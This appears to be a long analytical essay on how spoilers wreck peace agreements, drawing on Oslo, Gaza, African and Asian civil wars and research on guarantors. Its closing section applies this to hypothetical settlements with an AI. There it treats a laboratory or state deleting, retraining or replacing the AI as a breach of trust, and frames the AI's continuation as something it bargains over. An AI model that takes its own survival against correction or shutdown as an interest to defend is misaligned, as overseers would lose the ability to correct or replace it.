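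In April 1994 Hamas bombed buses in Afula and Hadera. Israel's official list gives eight deaths in Afula and five in Hadera, each one fewer than Fox News reported. That October Hamas kidnapped and killed an Israeli corporal, Nachshon Wachsman, and a suicide bomber killed 22 people on a Tel Aviv bus, a week before Israel signed a peace treaty with Jordan. Two more bombers killed 21 people at Beit Lid in January 1995. A Washington Institute account based on about 75 interviews with negotiators and experts describes the Hebron massacre and the Wachsman kidnapping as undermining talks under way, although the talks resumed each time.

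Kydd and Walter think the process survived Hamas's early attacks largely because Israelis considered Arafat weak. People who doubted that he could stop attacks could infer little about his intentions when one occurred. Just before the first accord, 75 per cent of Israelis expected it to bring more violence, although most supported it. In 1994 only 35 per cent believed the PLO could control terrorism even after taking over Gaza and Jericho. Peres, then a senior minister, used to say that Israel wanted 100 per cent effort from the PLO but did not expect 100 per cent success.

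They also argue that the April 1994 attacks failed because Hamas aimed them at settlers in the occupied territories, leaving most of Rabin's voters unaffected. This is hard to accept, since the attacks took place in Afula and Hadera, which are both inside Israel's pre-1967 borders.

On 4 November 1995 Yigal Amir, a Jewish law student who opposed the accords, shot Rabin dead after a peace rally in Tel Aviv. The killing removed a former army chief whom many Israelis trusted with their security, and Peres, the new prime minister, had to face the next bombings without him. It did not stop Oslo at once. Peres continued withdrawing troops from West Bank cities, which another Washington Institute analysis cites as evidence that Israeli extremists failed to stop the process.

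### The bombings of early 1996

Arafat won the first Palestinian presidential election on 20 January 1996 with 88 per cent of the vote, and turnout was high in Gaza, where Hamas was strongest. Kydd and Walter argue that this victory changed how Israelis interpreted attacks, because a leader so popular could presumably suppress Hamas without losing his own supporters.

Between 25 February and 4 March, four suicide bombings in Jerusalem, Ashkelon and Tel Aviv killed about 60 people. (*Sabotaging the Peace* gives 102, which seems too high.) Peres's 15-point lead over Benjamin Netanyahu, leader of the right-wing Likud party, disappeared within days, according to *Bombings test commitment to peace process* (Silver, 1996). Netanyahu won the election on 29 May by 50.5 per cent to 49.5, a margin of about 30,000 votes.

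Beliefnet's *Is Peacemaking Futile* (2004) claims that without the bombings Peres would have won an unprecedented mandate and probably made peace with Syria too. The claim about the election is plausible, although a lot can change in three months of campaigning and sympathy after Rabin's murder had probably inflated Peres's lead. The result was so narrow that other events could also have decided it. In April Israel bombarded southern Lebanon, and its shells killed more than 100 civilians sheltering at a UN base in Qana. Some Arab citizens of Israel, who might otherwise have voted for Peres, cast blank ballots.

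Comparing places gives better evidence that attacks change votes. The economists Berrebi and Klor found in 2008 that an attack in a locality within three months of an election raised support there for the right-wing bloc by 1.35 percentage points. But according to the fuller summary in Good Authority, deaths elsewhere increased support for the left in left-leaning areas, so one can't apply the 1.35 points to the whole country. Still, moving half a point of the national vote from Netanyahu to Peres would have reversed the result in 1996.

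### Did Israelis turn against Oslo?

In *Sabotaging the Peace*, Kydd and Walter write that Israeli support for the peace process fell more sharply between February and May 1996 than at any other time. The main monthly survey, Tel Aviv University's Peace Index, shows no such drop. Jewish Virtual Library's *Israeli Public Opinion Polls* reproduces the index's scores, in which higher numbers mean more support.

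| Month | Peace negotiations in general | Oslo accords |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 54.9 | 46.9 |
| November 1995 (after Rabin's murder) | 65.7 | 58.0 |
| January 1996 | 60.3 | 51.5 |
| February 1996 | 58.6 | 50.4 |
| March 1996 | 62.5 | 50.5 |
| April 1996 | 63.3 | 56.0 |
| May 1996 | 66.3 | 52.8 |

The pollster Tamar Hermann, who helped run the survey, told Hillel Schenker in an interview that the bombings made Israelis feel less safe but did not reduce their support for the peace process. A separate Gallup poll that Silver reported during the bombings found that 66 per cent still supported it.

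Hermann distrusted the jump in support in November 1995. She thought people were afraid to tell a stranger on the telephone that they opposed the process, in case they seemed to approve of the murder. The share who called themselves religious fell by half in the same survey, presumably because Amir was religious. Similar reluctance could have affected later answers, but it could have hidden a large fall in support only if it grew during the bombings.

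Many of the voters who left Peres seem to have wanted a leader who would demand more from Arafat, and most were not rejecting negotiations. Netanyahu had begun to say that Israel was obliged to honour the accords, so people could vote against the government without voting to end the process.

Hermann's other findings support Kydd and Walter's argument about Arafat. The share of Israelis who thought the Palestinian Authority was governing badly in matters unrelated to terrorism fell from 70 per cent in March 1995 to 28 per cent in January 1996. Yet after the bombings most Israelis were convinced that it was making little or no effort to prevent attacks. As the Authority came to look more competent, inability became a less convincing explanation for its failure to prevent them.

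### How well do the dates fit?

Kydd and Walter group Hamas's attacks from 1993 to 2001 around four agreements and two elections. The agreements were the first Oslo accord, the Cairo agreement, the treaty with Jordan and the Wye accord of October 1998. In the elections, held in 1996 and February 2001, Likud candidates defeated Labor prime ministers. Kydd and Walter argue that the attacks failed to prevent any of the agreements but contributed to both Labor defeats.

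This fits their theory, since Israelis thought Arafat was strong before both elections. It also fits a simpler explanation, that bombings can make a government lose an election but rarely make it abandon a policy it is committed to. Six cases are too few to show which explanation is right. The Wye accord is the most useful case, because Arafat still looked fairly strong in 1998 and Netanyahu signed despite ten attacks between July and October.

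*Sabotaging the Peace* gives several reasons for this. One is that Israeli support for Oslo had risen from 43.9 in August 1997 to 57.3 in October 1998. The Jewish Virtual Library table has the same two numbers with the years swapped, 57.3 in October 1997 and 43.9 in August 1998. If the table is right, support had fallen for most of that period and stood at only 47.2 in the month of the signing. The accord's design is a more convincing reason. Israel would withdraw in stages, after the Palestinians had met specific security commitments, and the CIA would check whether they had, so Israelis no longer had to infer Arafat's efforts from the number of bombs.

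Revenge could also explain the timing of some attacks. The Afula bombing came 40 days after the Hebron massacre, at the end of the traditional Muslim mourning period. In January 1996 Israeli agents killed Hamas's leading bomb-maker, Yahya Ayyash. Astro Awani's *How Israel squandered its chance* reports that Israel's security service expected any retaliation to come soon after his mourning period ended in mid-February, and the bombings began on 25 February. Kydd and Walter cite data against this explanation from the political scientist Joshua Goldstein and colleagues, who found that the Palestinian side did not generally reciprocate Israeli behaviour between 1991 and 1995. But those data combine Hamas with the PLO and the Palestinian Authority, so they are weak evidence about Hamas alone. Bueno de Mesquita found that deaths were about as common away from negotiations and elections as around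 them, which is another reason to doubt that sabotage explains most of the violence. Still, Hamas could have wanted both revenge and the end of Oslo.

### Policing one's own side

The Palestinian Authority arrested 200 Islamic militants in the first week of the 1996 bombings, but Silver noted that its police were still reluctant to confront Hamas's leaders. Over the following weeks the police detained hundreds more people, many without charge, and raided mosques and charities. The crackdown came too late to help Peres, and Hermann found that Israelis dismissed the Authority's announcements as propaganda for his re-election. Attacks became much rarer over the next two years.

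Slonim (1999), in *The Hamas and Terror*, notes that people who think progress in talks provokes terrorism cite this quiet period, when the talks were making little progress. Better policing would also have produced this pattern. Arafat could still relax the pressure, and he released Hamas prisoners after the second intifada, a Palestinian uprising, began in 2000. Israelis took this as proof that he could control the violence when he wanted to.

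Israel had to restrain its own extremists. In March 1994 the government banned Kach, Baruch Goldstein's former far-right movement, and its offshoot Kahane Chai. It detained several activists without trial, and a judicial inquiry concluded that Goldstein had acted alone. Ministers considered removing the few hundred settlers from the centre of Hebron but left them there, while the army placed the city's Palestinians under a long curfew. Israel's police and courts dealt firmly with individual offenders, including Amir, who received a life sentence. However, Palestinians could see that they faced heavier restrictions than the settlers, even though Palestinians had been the ones attacked. Israel was also much stronger than the Palestinian Authority, so by Kydd and Walter's reasoning its failures to control settlers should have damaged trust more than the Authority's failures to control militants,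 but their case study examines only Israeli trust in Palestinians.

Israelis who wanted Arafat to fight Hamas often cited the *Altalena*. The ship reached Israel in June 1948 with fighters and weapons for the Irgun, a right-wing militia that had just agreed to join the new Israeli army. The Irgun wanted some of the weapons for its own units. David Ben-Gurion, the prime minister, demanded all of them, and when talks failed he ordered the army to shell the ship off Tel Aviv. Sixteen Irgun members and three soldiers died in the fighting. The Irgun's leader, Menachem Begin, told his men not to start a civil war, and the army soon absorbed its remaining units. Begin entered parliament and became prime minister in 1977.

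Ben-Gurion took a serious risk when he ordered the shelling of the Altalena, the Irgun's arms ship, and it worked partly because he had advantages that Arafat lacked. He led a recognised state fighting for its survival, so nobody could easily accuse him of acting on an enemy's behalf. Begin, the Irgun's leader, chose to submit, and he had a political career open to him. If Arafat had attacked Hamas, he would have been fighting a popular movement while Israel still occupied most of the West Bank, in return for a state that Israel had not promised. He might have done more, but Hamas might have fought back.

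### Did the main parties cause the failure themselves?

Many people think Oslo failed mainly because of its terms and how the signatories behaved, and that Hamas and the Israeli far right played a secondary part. The number of settlers in the West Bank, excluding East Jerusalem, grew from about 110,000 in 1993 to about 190,000 in 2000. Palestinians argued that this violated a 1995 promise by both sides not to change the status of the territories before a final agreement. Israel replied that the accords did not prohibit building, and accused the Palestinian Authority of tolerating incitement and failing to confiscate illegal weapons.

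Gush Shalom's *Camp David* adds that Netanyahu did not fulfill several signed obligations, and that his Labor successor, Ehud Barak, delayed implementing Wye and was reluctant to confront the settlers. These were choices by elected governments. *Conflicted are the Peacemakers* also puts much of the blame on the moderates, whose ambivalence about peace undermined the process. On that view, Kydd and Walter's question of whether the moderates are sincere has no clear answer, because leaders may want peace and still be unwilling to do what it requires.

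The timing of the final breakdown supports this account. Barak and Arafat failed to reach a permanent agreement at Camp David in July 2000, after almost two years with few attacks, so recent bombings can't explain the failure. The second intifada began in September, after the Likud leader Ariel Sharon visited the Temple Mount, a site in Jerusalem sacred to Jews and Muslims. The Washington Institute analysis argues that Arafat had been preparing to promote violence to pressure Israel. An international committee under George Mitchell, who had earlier chaired the Northern Ireland talks, found no basis in 2001 for concluding that the Palestinian Authority had planned the violence or that Israel had planned a lethal response.

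Spoilers explain the slowdown after 1996 much better than they explain the failure at Camp David. The bombings helped elect a government that was slower to withdraw, and the delay gave settlements more time to grow and Palestinians more reason to doubt that the interim period would end. The terms of the agreements also helped the spoilers. Each withdrawal needed a new political decision, which gave opponents many opportunities to interfere. Because the final borders were not settled, moderates could not show their own people what they would get for enduring the violence. A 2006 paper from the United States Institute of Peace similarly argues that mistaken assumptions about the conflict allowed extremists to drive out moderates, and that even wiser leaders might have made the same errors.

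### The Gaza ceasefire of October 2025

In October 2023 Hamas led an attack from Gaza that killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and Israel then fought a war that killed tens of thousands of Palestinians. A ceasefire based on President Donald Trump's 20-point plan took effect in October 2025. Hamas was now a party to the agreement, so most alleged violations came from the signatories themselves.

Trump's plan created a Board of Peace to oversee the transition. On 30 July 2026 Trump announced that the Board had agreed terms for disarmament. Under those terms, Israeli forces would withdraw as Hamas and other groups surrendered their weapons in phases, according to Reuters' *Trump says Board of Peace reached deal for Hamas’ complete disarmament* (2026). Hamas accepted the next day. An Israeli political source said the terms did not satisfactorily address Israel's demand for full demilitarisation,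 according to Al-Monitor's *Hamas agrees to disarm under Trump plan, but no word from Israel* (2026).

By late November disarmament had not begun, and the Board's report to the UN Security Council blamed both sides. The Irish Times' *Trump’s Board of Peace accuses Israel and Hamas* (2026) notes near-daily Israeli strikes and continued attacks by Hamas fighters on Israeli troops. Lee and Amiri's *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza, warning of ceasefire collapse* (2026) reports that the Board also criticised Israel for restricting supplies and keeping out the civilian administration meant to run Gaza.

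Each side blamed the other. Israel wanted Hamas to disarm completely first. Naharnet's *Hamas calls for 'genuine ceasefire' in Gaza* (2026) reports that Hamas said it was committed to the disarmament agreement and called for a "genuine ceasefire". Josh Gruenbaum, an adviser to the Board of Peace, said that disarmament could not start until an international force and local police were in place, and that Israel had not taken the steps needed to admit them. Israeli officials accused the Board of giving in to Hamas and of planning to rebuild Gaza before Hamas had surrendered any weapons. Gruenbaum denied this in The Jerusalem Post's *Board of Peace urges Israel to advance Hamas disarmament framework*. On 29 November Israel announced that it would let the international force in.

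Even the order of the steps is unclear. Reuters described Israel withdrawing as Hamas disarmed, but the Board told The Jerusalem Post that Israel would withdraw only once Hamas had fully disarmed. Israel had accepted Trump's original plan but not the July terms, so refusing to carry out the July terms would not necessarily breach anything it agreed to. Southey (2026), in *The Ceaseless Ceasefire*, objects to the agreement itself because it lets outside powers decide when Israeli control ends. If she is right, full compliance could still leave Palestinians without self-government.

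### Breaches by signatories and by factions

When a signatory orders an attack, the other side learns much more about that signatory's intentions than it would from an attack by a splinter group. In the Omagh example, trust fell only from 0.7 to 0.67, because the bombers had already left the movement. If a government's own air force carried out a strike that plainly broke the agreement, trust would fall much further. A sincere government might do this by mistake 5 per cent of the time, while an insincere one might do it 80 per cent of the time, so trust would fall from 0.7 to about 0.13. An AI's trust would fall for the same reason if a state that was party to a settlement with it ordered one of the state's laboratories to delete the AI.

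The remedies also differ. Better policing or shared intelligence can help against a splinter group that both signatories oppose, but neither helps when a signatory controls the attackers. That second case calls for pressure on the signatory, clearer terms or a different bargain. Mistaking one case for the other either lets a faction end the agreement or lets a government blame extremists for its own violations.

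Hamas never signed the Oslo accords, so its attacks in 1996 did not break any promise of its own. But the PLO had promised to restrain Hamas, and would have broken that promise if it had not made a serious effort. An investigator therefore has to find out both who planted a bomb and what the signatory did before and after the attack.

Gaza shows how hard it can be during a war to tell whether a signatory or a splinter group broke a truce. On 19 October 2025, nine days into the ceasefire, militants killed two Israeli soldiers in Rafah. Israel blamed Hamas and killed dozens of people in retaliatory strikes. Hamas's armed wing said it had lost contact with its fighters in the area months earlier, and Trump suggested that Hamas's leaders might not have been involved. If Hamas was telling the truth, the attack was closer to the act of a splinter group, and Israel's response punished people who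 had no power to prevent it. If Hamas was lying, a signatory had broken the truce.

*Israeli strike kills Hamas' military chief in Gaza* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that an Israeli airstrike in Gaza City killed Hamas's military chief, Nafiz Sobaih, on 6 December 2026. In this case it was clear who was responsible. The dispute in such cases is over whether the ceasefire allowed the strike, which forensic work on the bomb can't settle.

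## Across many civil wars, how often do spoilers succeed, and what stops them?

Northern Ireland, Colombia and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict are a poor guide to how often spoilers succeed, because they are well known partly for opponents' persistent attacks on their agreements. Reiter (2016) writes in *Fighting Over Peace* that most peace agreements face no such threat. According to Nascimento (2018) in *Peace Processes and the Role of Spoilers*, Reiter studied 300 civil-war agreements signed since the early 1990s and concluded that spoiling seriously endangers an agreement only under specific circumstances.

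Some spoilers want to end an agreement and others want to change it. Right-wing paramilitaries tried to wreck settlements in Guatemala and El Salvador in the early 1990s and achieved very little. Nepal's Maoist rebels signed a peace agreement in November 2006, then withdrew some months later and threatened to go back to war. The government changed the electoral system, and the Maoists returned to the agreement and became the largest party in government after the elections. Reiter counts this as spoiling that may have strengthened the peace, but Nepal's government couldn't have been sure in 2007 that it wasn't dealing with another UNITA. Counting hard bargaining as spoiling makes any overall success rate difficult to interpret.

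### Does leaving a group out restart the war?

Many scholars and mediators have held that a settlement should include every armed group, because any group left out will keep fighting and may draw the signatories back into war. Nilsson (2008), in *Partial Peace*, tested this on 82 agreements in 40 internal conflicts from 1989 to 2004. She counted peace as broken if fighting between the government and a rebel group killed at least 25 people in a year, starting with the year after the signing. By that measure, signatories fought each other again after 29 agreements, and the count rises to 45 when fighting by excluded groups is included. Spoilers can't have caused all of these failures, because signatories also return to war for their own reasons.

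Where an agreement left out at least one group, the risk of renewed violence from any party was 84 per cent higher. An excluded group was about twice as likely to fight as one that had signed. But exclusion had no significant effect on whether the signatories kept the peace with each other, even when the excluded groups were still fighting. In Colombia, for example, the EPL, a guerrilla group, signed an agreement in 1991, and its peace with the government lasted 13 years by this measure, although the FARC and the ELN kept fighting.

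Nilsson's explanation is that the parties know which groups are missing when they sign, so they have already allowed for attacks from them. This also fits the trust model, because nobody blames a signatory for failing to control a group it never claimed to control.

The finding is weaker than it first appears because the most detailed analysis included only 33 cases of signatories returning to war. Its estimates are compatible with anything from a 60 per cent fall in the signatories' risk to a rise of about 170 per cent when an excluded group is fighting. The study did not find a large effect, but there could still be one. It is also less informative about splinter factions than about groups that were outside from the start. In the Philippines, the Moro National Liberation Front made peace in 1996, and one of its factions later fought the government. Nilsson counts the Front itself as having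 kept its word, which is reasonable, but it means that a movement can lose fighters to a new war without being counted as a failure.

The War Prevention Initiative summarises a 2019 study by Ghais that concludes from the Philippines and Chad that excluding some rebels can prolong a war, which is nearly the opposite lesson. The two studies measure different things. In the Philippines, the 1996 signatories largely kept their peace, while the Moro Islamic Liberation Front stayed outside the deal and did not sign a final agreement until 2014. Leaving it out may well have prolonged the war in Mindanao without ending the earlier deal.

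Including everyone can also make a settlement harder to reach. The political scientist David Cunningham (2006) used monthly data on the parties to civil wars begun since the Second World War and found that wars lasted longer when more parties had the power to block a settlement. Each additional party narrows the range of terms that everyone will accept, and each has a reason to hold out for a better offer than the others got. Long wars also give new armed groups time to form, so some of the correlation may run the other way. His study measures how long wars last, so it can't show how often a party with a veto wrecks a signed agreement.

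### Terrorism around negotiations

Michael Findley and Joseph Young studied terrorist attacks using a large database of conflicts in countries including Angola, Bangladesh, Colombia and Iraq. They found that terrorism by fringe groups can derail a peace process, and that attacks after a lull in the violence are often followed by a return to civil war, according to American University's *Spoiling for a Fight* (2016). Young advises moderates to expect such attacks and not to read them as proof that the other side isn't serious.

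The study did not try to establish why the attackers acted. Some may have wanted to destroy the talks and others to demand a place in them. Cause and effect are also unclear, because a bombing after a quiet period could restart a war or be the first sign that one side had already decided to fight. Nilsson's result is compatible with this one, because a group can fail to break most agreements and still break a few, and because Findley and Young's cases include talks that had not yet produced an agreement.

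### Guarantors and peacekeepers

Barbara Walter, who developed the trust model with Kydd, had earlier argued that the hardest part of ending a civil war comes after the signing. In *Committing to Peace*, a 2002 book on 72 civil wars that began between 1940 and 1992, she argues that combatants often go back to war after signing a comprehensive agreement because they can't enforce the terms themselves. A rebel army that disarms gives up its only means of punishing a government that cheats. This commitment problem becomes much smaller if an outside power promises to protect both sides while they disarm, and Walter found that settlements with such a guarantee were far more likely to succeed.

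Stedman objects that this view attributes every breach to fear. A guarantee can reassure a party that would like to comply, but it offers nothing to a leader who signed only because he expected to win the election.

In a 2008 book, Virginia Page Fortna compared civil-war ceasefires of the 1990s with and without peacekeepers. She estimated that peacekeepers cut the risk of renewed war by more than half, and that missions relying on the parties' consent did about as well as missions with authority to use force. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from monitoring, mediation and reassurance. But she measured renewed war, which a mission could prevent while small groups kept killing people.

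Nilsson's figures are less encouraging. The risk of violence was lower with UN peacekeepers present in most of her comparisons, but never by a statistically significant margin. A government and a rebel group were about twice as likely to fight when peacekeepers from other organisations were present. Those missions may have gone to worse wars, or the countries that sent them may have favoured one side. Ogutcu Fu argues in *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements* that states which intervened in a war continue to influence their ally's decisions after the agreement, so a foreign patron can be either the best guarantor available or the spoiler's main source of support.

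### Stedman's three strategies

The statistics don't show what a guarantor should do when a particular group starts to break an agreement. Stedman compared five cases from the 1990s where the United Nations was the main outside body overseeing the peace. He sorted the responses into inducement, which gives the spoiler some of what it wants; socialisation, which sets rules of acceptable conduct and rewards the group for following them or punishes it for breaking them; and coercion. Coercion includes military force and two milder forms, which are continuing the peace process on a fixed timetable whether or not the spoiler joins (the "departing train") and threatening to withdraw the outside powers.

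| Spoiler | Main strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RENAMO, Mozambique | Inducement with socialisation | Accepted electoral defeat and disarmed |
| UNITA, Angola | Inducement | Continued its offensive |
| Khmer Rouge, Cambodia | Departing train | Lost influence and later broke apart |
| State of Cambodia, the sitting government | Inducement | Kept power after losing an election |
| Hutu extremists, Rwanda | Threat of withdrawal | Launched a genocide |

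In Mozambique, RENAMO boycotted the peace process for three months. The UN's representative, Aldo Ajello, had a $15 million Italian fund to help the movement become a political party, and he could make the money conditional on its compliance. Neighbouring leaders met RENAMO's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, and treated him as a legitimate politician, a status he would lose if he returned to war. The British Academy's *The political integration of armed groups in a changing global security landscape* notes that rebels who enter politics through a settlement must often accept only partial integration and share power with former enemies. Money and recognition may have made such an unattractive settlement easier for RENAMO to accept.

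The payments also encouraged Dhlakama to make new demands. Ajello's threat to withdraw the mission worked briefly in 1993, but by 1994 the UN had spent $800 million and nobody believed it would leave before the election. When RENAMO tried to boycott the vote that October, Zimbabwe and South Africa warned Dhlakama that they would not tolerate it, and he backed down.

Inducement failed in Angola. In the September 1992 presidential election, UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, won 40 per cent of the vote to the incumbent's 49.5. He alleged fraud and sent his army across the country. American diplomats in Angola wanted to give him an ultimatum backed by the threat of force, but the United States instead pressed the elected government to share power with him. He returned to serious talks only in November 1993, after the government's army had reversed his gains, the United States had recognised the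 government and the UN had imposed sanctions.

The Khmer Rouge demanded that the UN expel Cambodia's ethnic Vietnamese residents and dismantle the existing administration. Yasushi Akashi, who led the UN mission, refused, but said the Khmer Rouge could still rejoin the peace process. The UN redeployed its peacekeepers to protect the 1993 election, with help from soldiers of the other Cambodian factions. China and Thailand, which had helped the Khmer Rouge, supported the vote. The Khmer Rouge attacked UN staff that spring but did not mount a full offensive, and internal revolts had almost destroyed it by 1997.

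That success made the UN dependent on the remaining parties. During the campaign, the State of Cambodia's police murdered members of the opposition, and the UN did little about it. After the government lost the election, its supporters rioted and threatened secession, and the UN accepted a coalition that gave the governing party more power than it had won. In July 1997 that party drove its coalition partner out by force.

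The worst failure came in Rwanda. The main rebel movement had blocked the CDR, the Hutu extremist party, from joining the new government, although the United States and France wanted it included. The peace agreement, the Arusha Accords, contained no plan for restraining the party. In January 1994 the UN commander, Roméo Dallaire, passed on a defector's warning that militias were training for genocide. His superiors told him to search for weapons only with the local authorities, some of whom the defector had implicated. On 5 April the Security Council threatened to end the mission unless the parties carried out the accords. President Habyarimana gave in the next day and was assassinated that night. The threat did not deter the extremists, because they wanted the UN to leave.

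From these cases Stedman concludes that inducement suits limited spoilers, that greedy spoilers need socialisation backed by some coercion, and that total spoilers can only be managed by force or by going ahead without them, which he calls the "departing train" strategy. He also found that both successes depended on outside powers agreeing about which demands were legitimate. With five cases and several strategies, these conclusions are closer to informed hypotheses than tested findings. Nobody in the five cases tried socialisation by itself. Stedman also measures success by whether the spoiler ended up weaker than its opponents, so he counts the Khmer Rouge case as a success even though Cambodia soon had a coup.

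### Character or opportunity?

The political scientists Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major challenged this approach in a 2006 article, *The Perils of Profiling*, arguing that a group's power and opportunities predict spoiling better than its character does. On their account, even a fanatical leader can't wreck an agreement without the means, and a fairly moderate one may break it if he expects to gain more by fighting. Guarantors should therefore spend less effort diagnosing motives and more making defection unprofitable.

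Much of Stedman's own evidence supports them. UNITA kept a disciplined army through the transition while government soldiers deserted, and it could sell diamonds to pay for a war. RENAMO had only a few thousand troops left by the election and no comparable income, and its old patron, South Africa, wanted peace. If Dhlakama had commanded Savimbi's army, he might have looked just as greedy. The reasoning can also be circular, since observers often infer a group's type from whether it spoiled.

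Findley (2007), in *Spoiling the Peace or Seeking the Spoils?*, reached a similar view using a computer simulation of armed groups deciding whether to cooperate during negotiation, agreement and implementation. He tested its predictions on civil wars from 1945 to 1999, and many held up. Capability and opportunity shaped the incentive to spoil, and groups had different reasons for spoiling at different stages. However, a simulation can generate many predictions, and support for "many" of them means that some failed.

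But opportunity doesn't determine what a group will do with it. Savimbi turned down a share of power when he could probably have had one, and the Rwandan extremists chose mass murder at enormous risk to themselves. Capability also doesn't fully explain why the Khmer Rouge lost, since it had gems and timber to sell. Stedman never claimed that character alone explains what spoilers do, and he defines a greedy spoiler as one that responds to costs and risks. E-IR's *Reconciling Actor-Based and Context-Based Theories* treats the two approaches as compatible, which seems right. But Greenhill and Major have the better practical advice, because an official can count soldiers and trace diamond sales before an election, while the American officials who knew Savimbi best were among the last to see what he wanted.

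### Restraint inside militant groups

Outside pressure limits violence, but so do militants themselves, and few groups do as much harm as they could. *How the “Internal Brakes” on Violent Escalation Work and Fail* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2021) examines how members held one another back in three British movements: jihadists, the extreme right and animal liberation activists. Members argued that more violence would backfire, that it was wrong, or that it wasn't the sort of thing their group did. Sometimes they came to see outsiders as possible allies, and sometimes they built limits into the organisation.

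These brakes depended on events outside the group. After the far-right British National Party won a council seat in east London in 1993, members who wanted electoral respectability gained influence. The party phased out its street activity and barred Combat 18, its violent offshoot, from the party. Combat 18 then became more violent, because the members who favoured restraint had less influence over it. In the early 1980s some animal liberation activists replaced secret raids with mass daytime invasions of laboratories, which involved less theft and damage. After mass arrests and heavy sentences, the movement went back to secret raids.

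Both episodes are relevant to peace agreements. Expelling hardliners may protect the leaders' reputation, as the Real IRA's departure protected Sinn Féin, but it also separates the hardliners from the people best placed to talk them out of an attack. A state that severely punishes a movement's milder tactics may weaken the case for restraint within the movement. However, none of these groups had signed a peace agreement, and Busher and colleagues did not try to measure how common or effective the brakes were.

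### What the data leave out

All the studies of signed agreements may miss the most dangerous cases, because leaders who expect spoilers to wreck a deal may never sign it. Toft notes in *Peace through Security* that only about a fifth of civil wars end in a negotiated settlement.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 40 possible agreements face powerful spoilers, who would destroy 30 of them. If leaders foresee 25 of those failures and refuse to sign, researchers will find 15 agreements, of which 5 collapsed. The spoilers will seem to succeed a third of the time, although they would have destroyed three-quarters of the possible agreements. Nilsson acknowledges that some deals never materialise for this reason. Her finding therefore applies to agreements that the signatories thought could survive the excluded groups, and it doesn't show that any government can safely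 leave a strong group out.

Guarantors also choose which cases to take. Suppose peace lasts in 80 per cent of easy cases and 40 per cent of hard ones, whether or not there is a guarantor. If guarantors accept three easy cases for every hard one, peace will last in 70 per cent of the cases they take. If the cases they decline have the opposite mix, peace will last in only 50 per cent of those. Comparing the two groups would make it look as if guarantors had raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, when they had no effect.

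Fortna found that peacekeepers tended to go where peace was hardest to keep, so a simple comparison of cases with and without them would understate their effect. That is fairly strong evidence that peacekeeping works. It is weaker evidence for the guarantees Walter studied, because an outside power may promise to enforce a treaty only when the parties already seem likely to honour it.

### Which restraints have the best evidence?

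No study has compared all the restraints on the same set of conflicts, so any ranking involves judgement. This ranking goes from the restraint with the strongest evidence to the one with the weakest.

1. Peacekeepers and monitors whom the parties have accepted come first. The evidence covers many wars, and Fortna dealt directly with the most obvious source of bias. It is better evidence about preventing a return to full-scale war than about stopping a small faction.
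2. Bringing a group into the agreement and sharing power with it comes next. In Nilsson's data, agreements with power-sharing had about half the risk of renewed violence, although groups that are ready for peace may also be the ones that accept such terms. *Peace for Our Time* adds that power-sharing often keeps the signatories from fighting while excluded groups, splinters and new rebels carry on.
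3. Cutting off money, weapons and foreign support has less statistical backing but a consistent record across cases. RENAMO and the Real IRA lacked resources and achieved little, while UNITA and Colombia's dissidents had plenty.
4. Going ahead without the spoiler worked in Cambodia and, after Omagh, in Northern Ireland. Nilsson's results are compatible with it. It requires signatories strong enough to survive the attacks, and Rwanda's moderates were not.
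5. Punishment and persuasion within the spoiler's own side have a good theory behind them and some telling cases, including the *Altalena*, but nobody has measured how often they work.
6. Threatening to abandon the peace process has the worst record. It won a few months of cooperation in Mozambique, and in Rwanda it encouraged the people who wanted the process to fail.

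## Who could break a deal with an AI, and how?

Greenhill and Major advised guarantors to look at a group's means before guessing at its motives. Nobody has made a settlement with an AI, so any account of who would break one is an inference, but we can already identify some of the means. The main one is computing power, and a few companies own most of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent.

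### A laboratory

A developer is well placed to break a deal with its own AI, because it controls the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and usually the machines that run it. It could delete or retrain the AI, train a replacement, or supply less computing power than it promised. Its motive might be commercial, since computing power set aside for the AI earns the company nothing. On Salib and Goldstein's argument, a developer also always has some reason to prefer a system that shares more of its goals. The temptation would be strongest for a developer losing customers to rivals outside the settlement.

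Training a replacement might take only a small share of a large laboratory's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of comparison. A million H100s would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, so about 1 per cent of OpenAI's chips could have handled one such run. Training a competitive model now takes much more computing power, but a secret project might still be hard to spot among the company's other work.

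Withholding computing power from the AI would hurt it only if it had no other supplier. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models bargaining between humans and AI and finds that suppliers of something the AI needs have no leverage if it can get the same thing from a competitor. An AI with its own money could buy from another cloud company, but one whose settlement tied it to a single provider would have no alternative if that provider cut it off. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so a cloud company could also make a laboratory break its promises by withholding that hardware.

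A laboratory that signed a settlement and then secretly cheated would be an inside spoiler, and probably a greedy one, since it would take back more of what it had conceded whenever it expected to get away with it. A promise that is only morally binding would do little to deter such a laboratory. In September 2026 AI companies signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

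AI laboratories also have factions. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. In Stedman's terms, replacing a leader achieves little if the followers want the same things. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future systems, resigned in May 2024 and publicly complained that the company had put products ahead of safety. People with that worry might be the first to expose a secret breach. But an employee might also decide that the settlement endangered humanity and delete the AI against the company's orders.

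Anthropic began in 2021 as a breakaway group of OpenAI staff. They left without a copy of OpenAI's model, but by the end of 2025 their company used about two-thirds as much computing power as OpenAI. Unlike the Real IRA, they made up for what they had left behind, using their expertise and money from investors.

### A state

A government can order a laboratory on its territory to hand over, retrain or delete an AI, and it can confiscate what the AI owns. Its promises may also last only until the next election, as the disarmed fighters in Putumayo found when Colombia's new president closed their zone.

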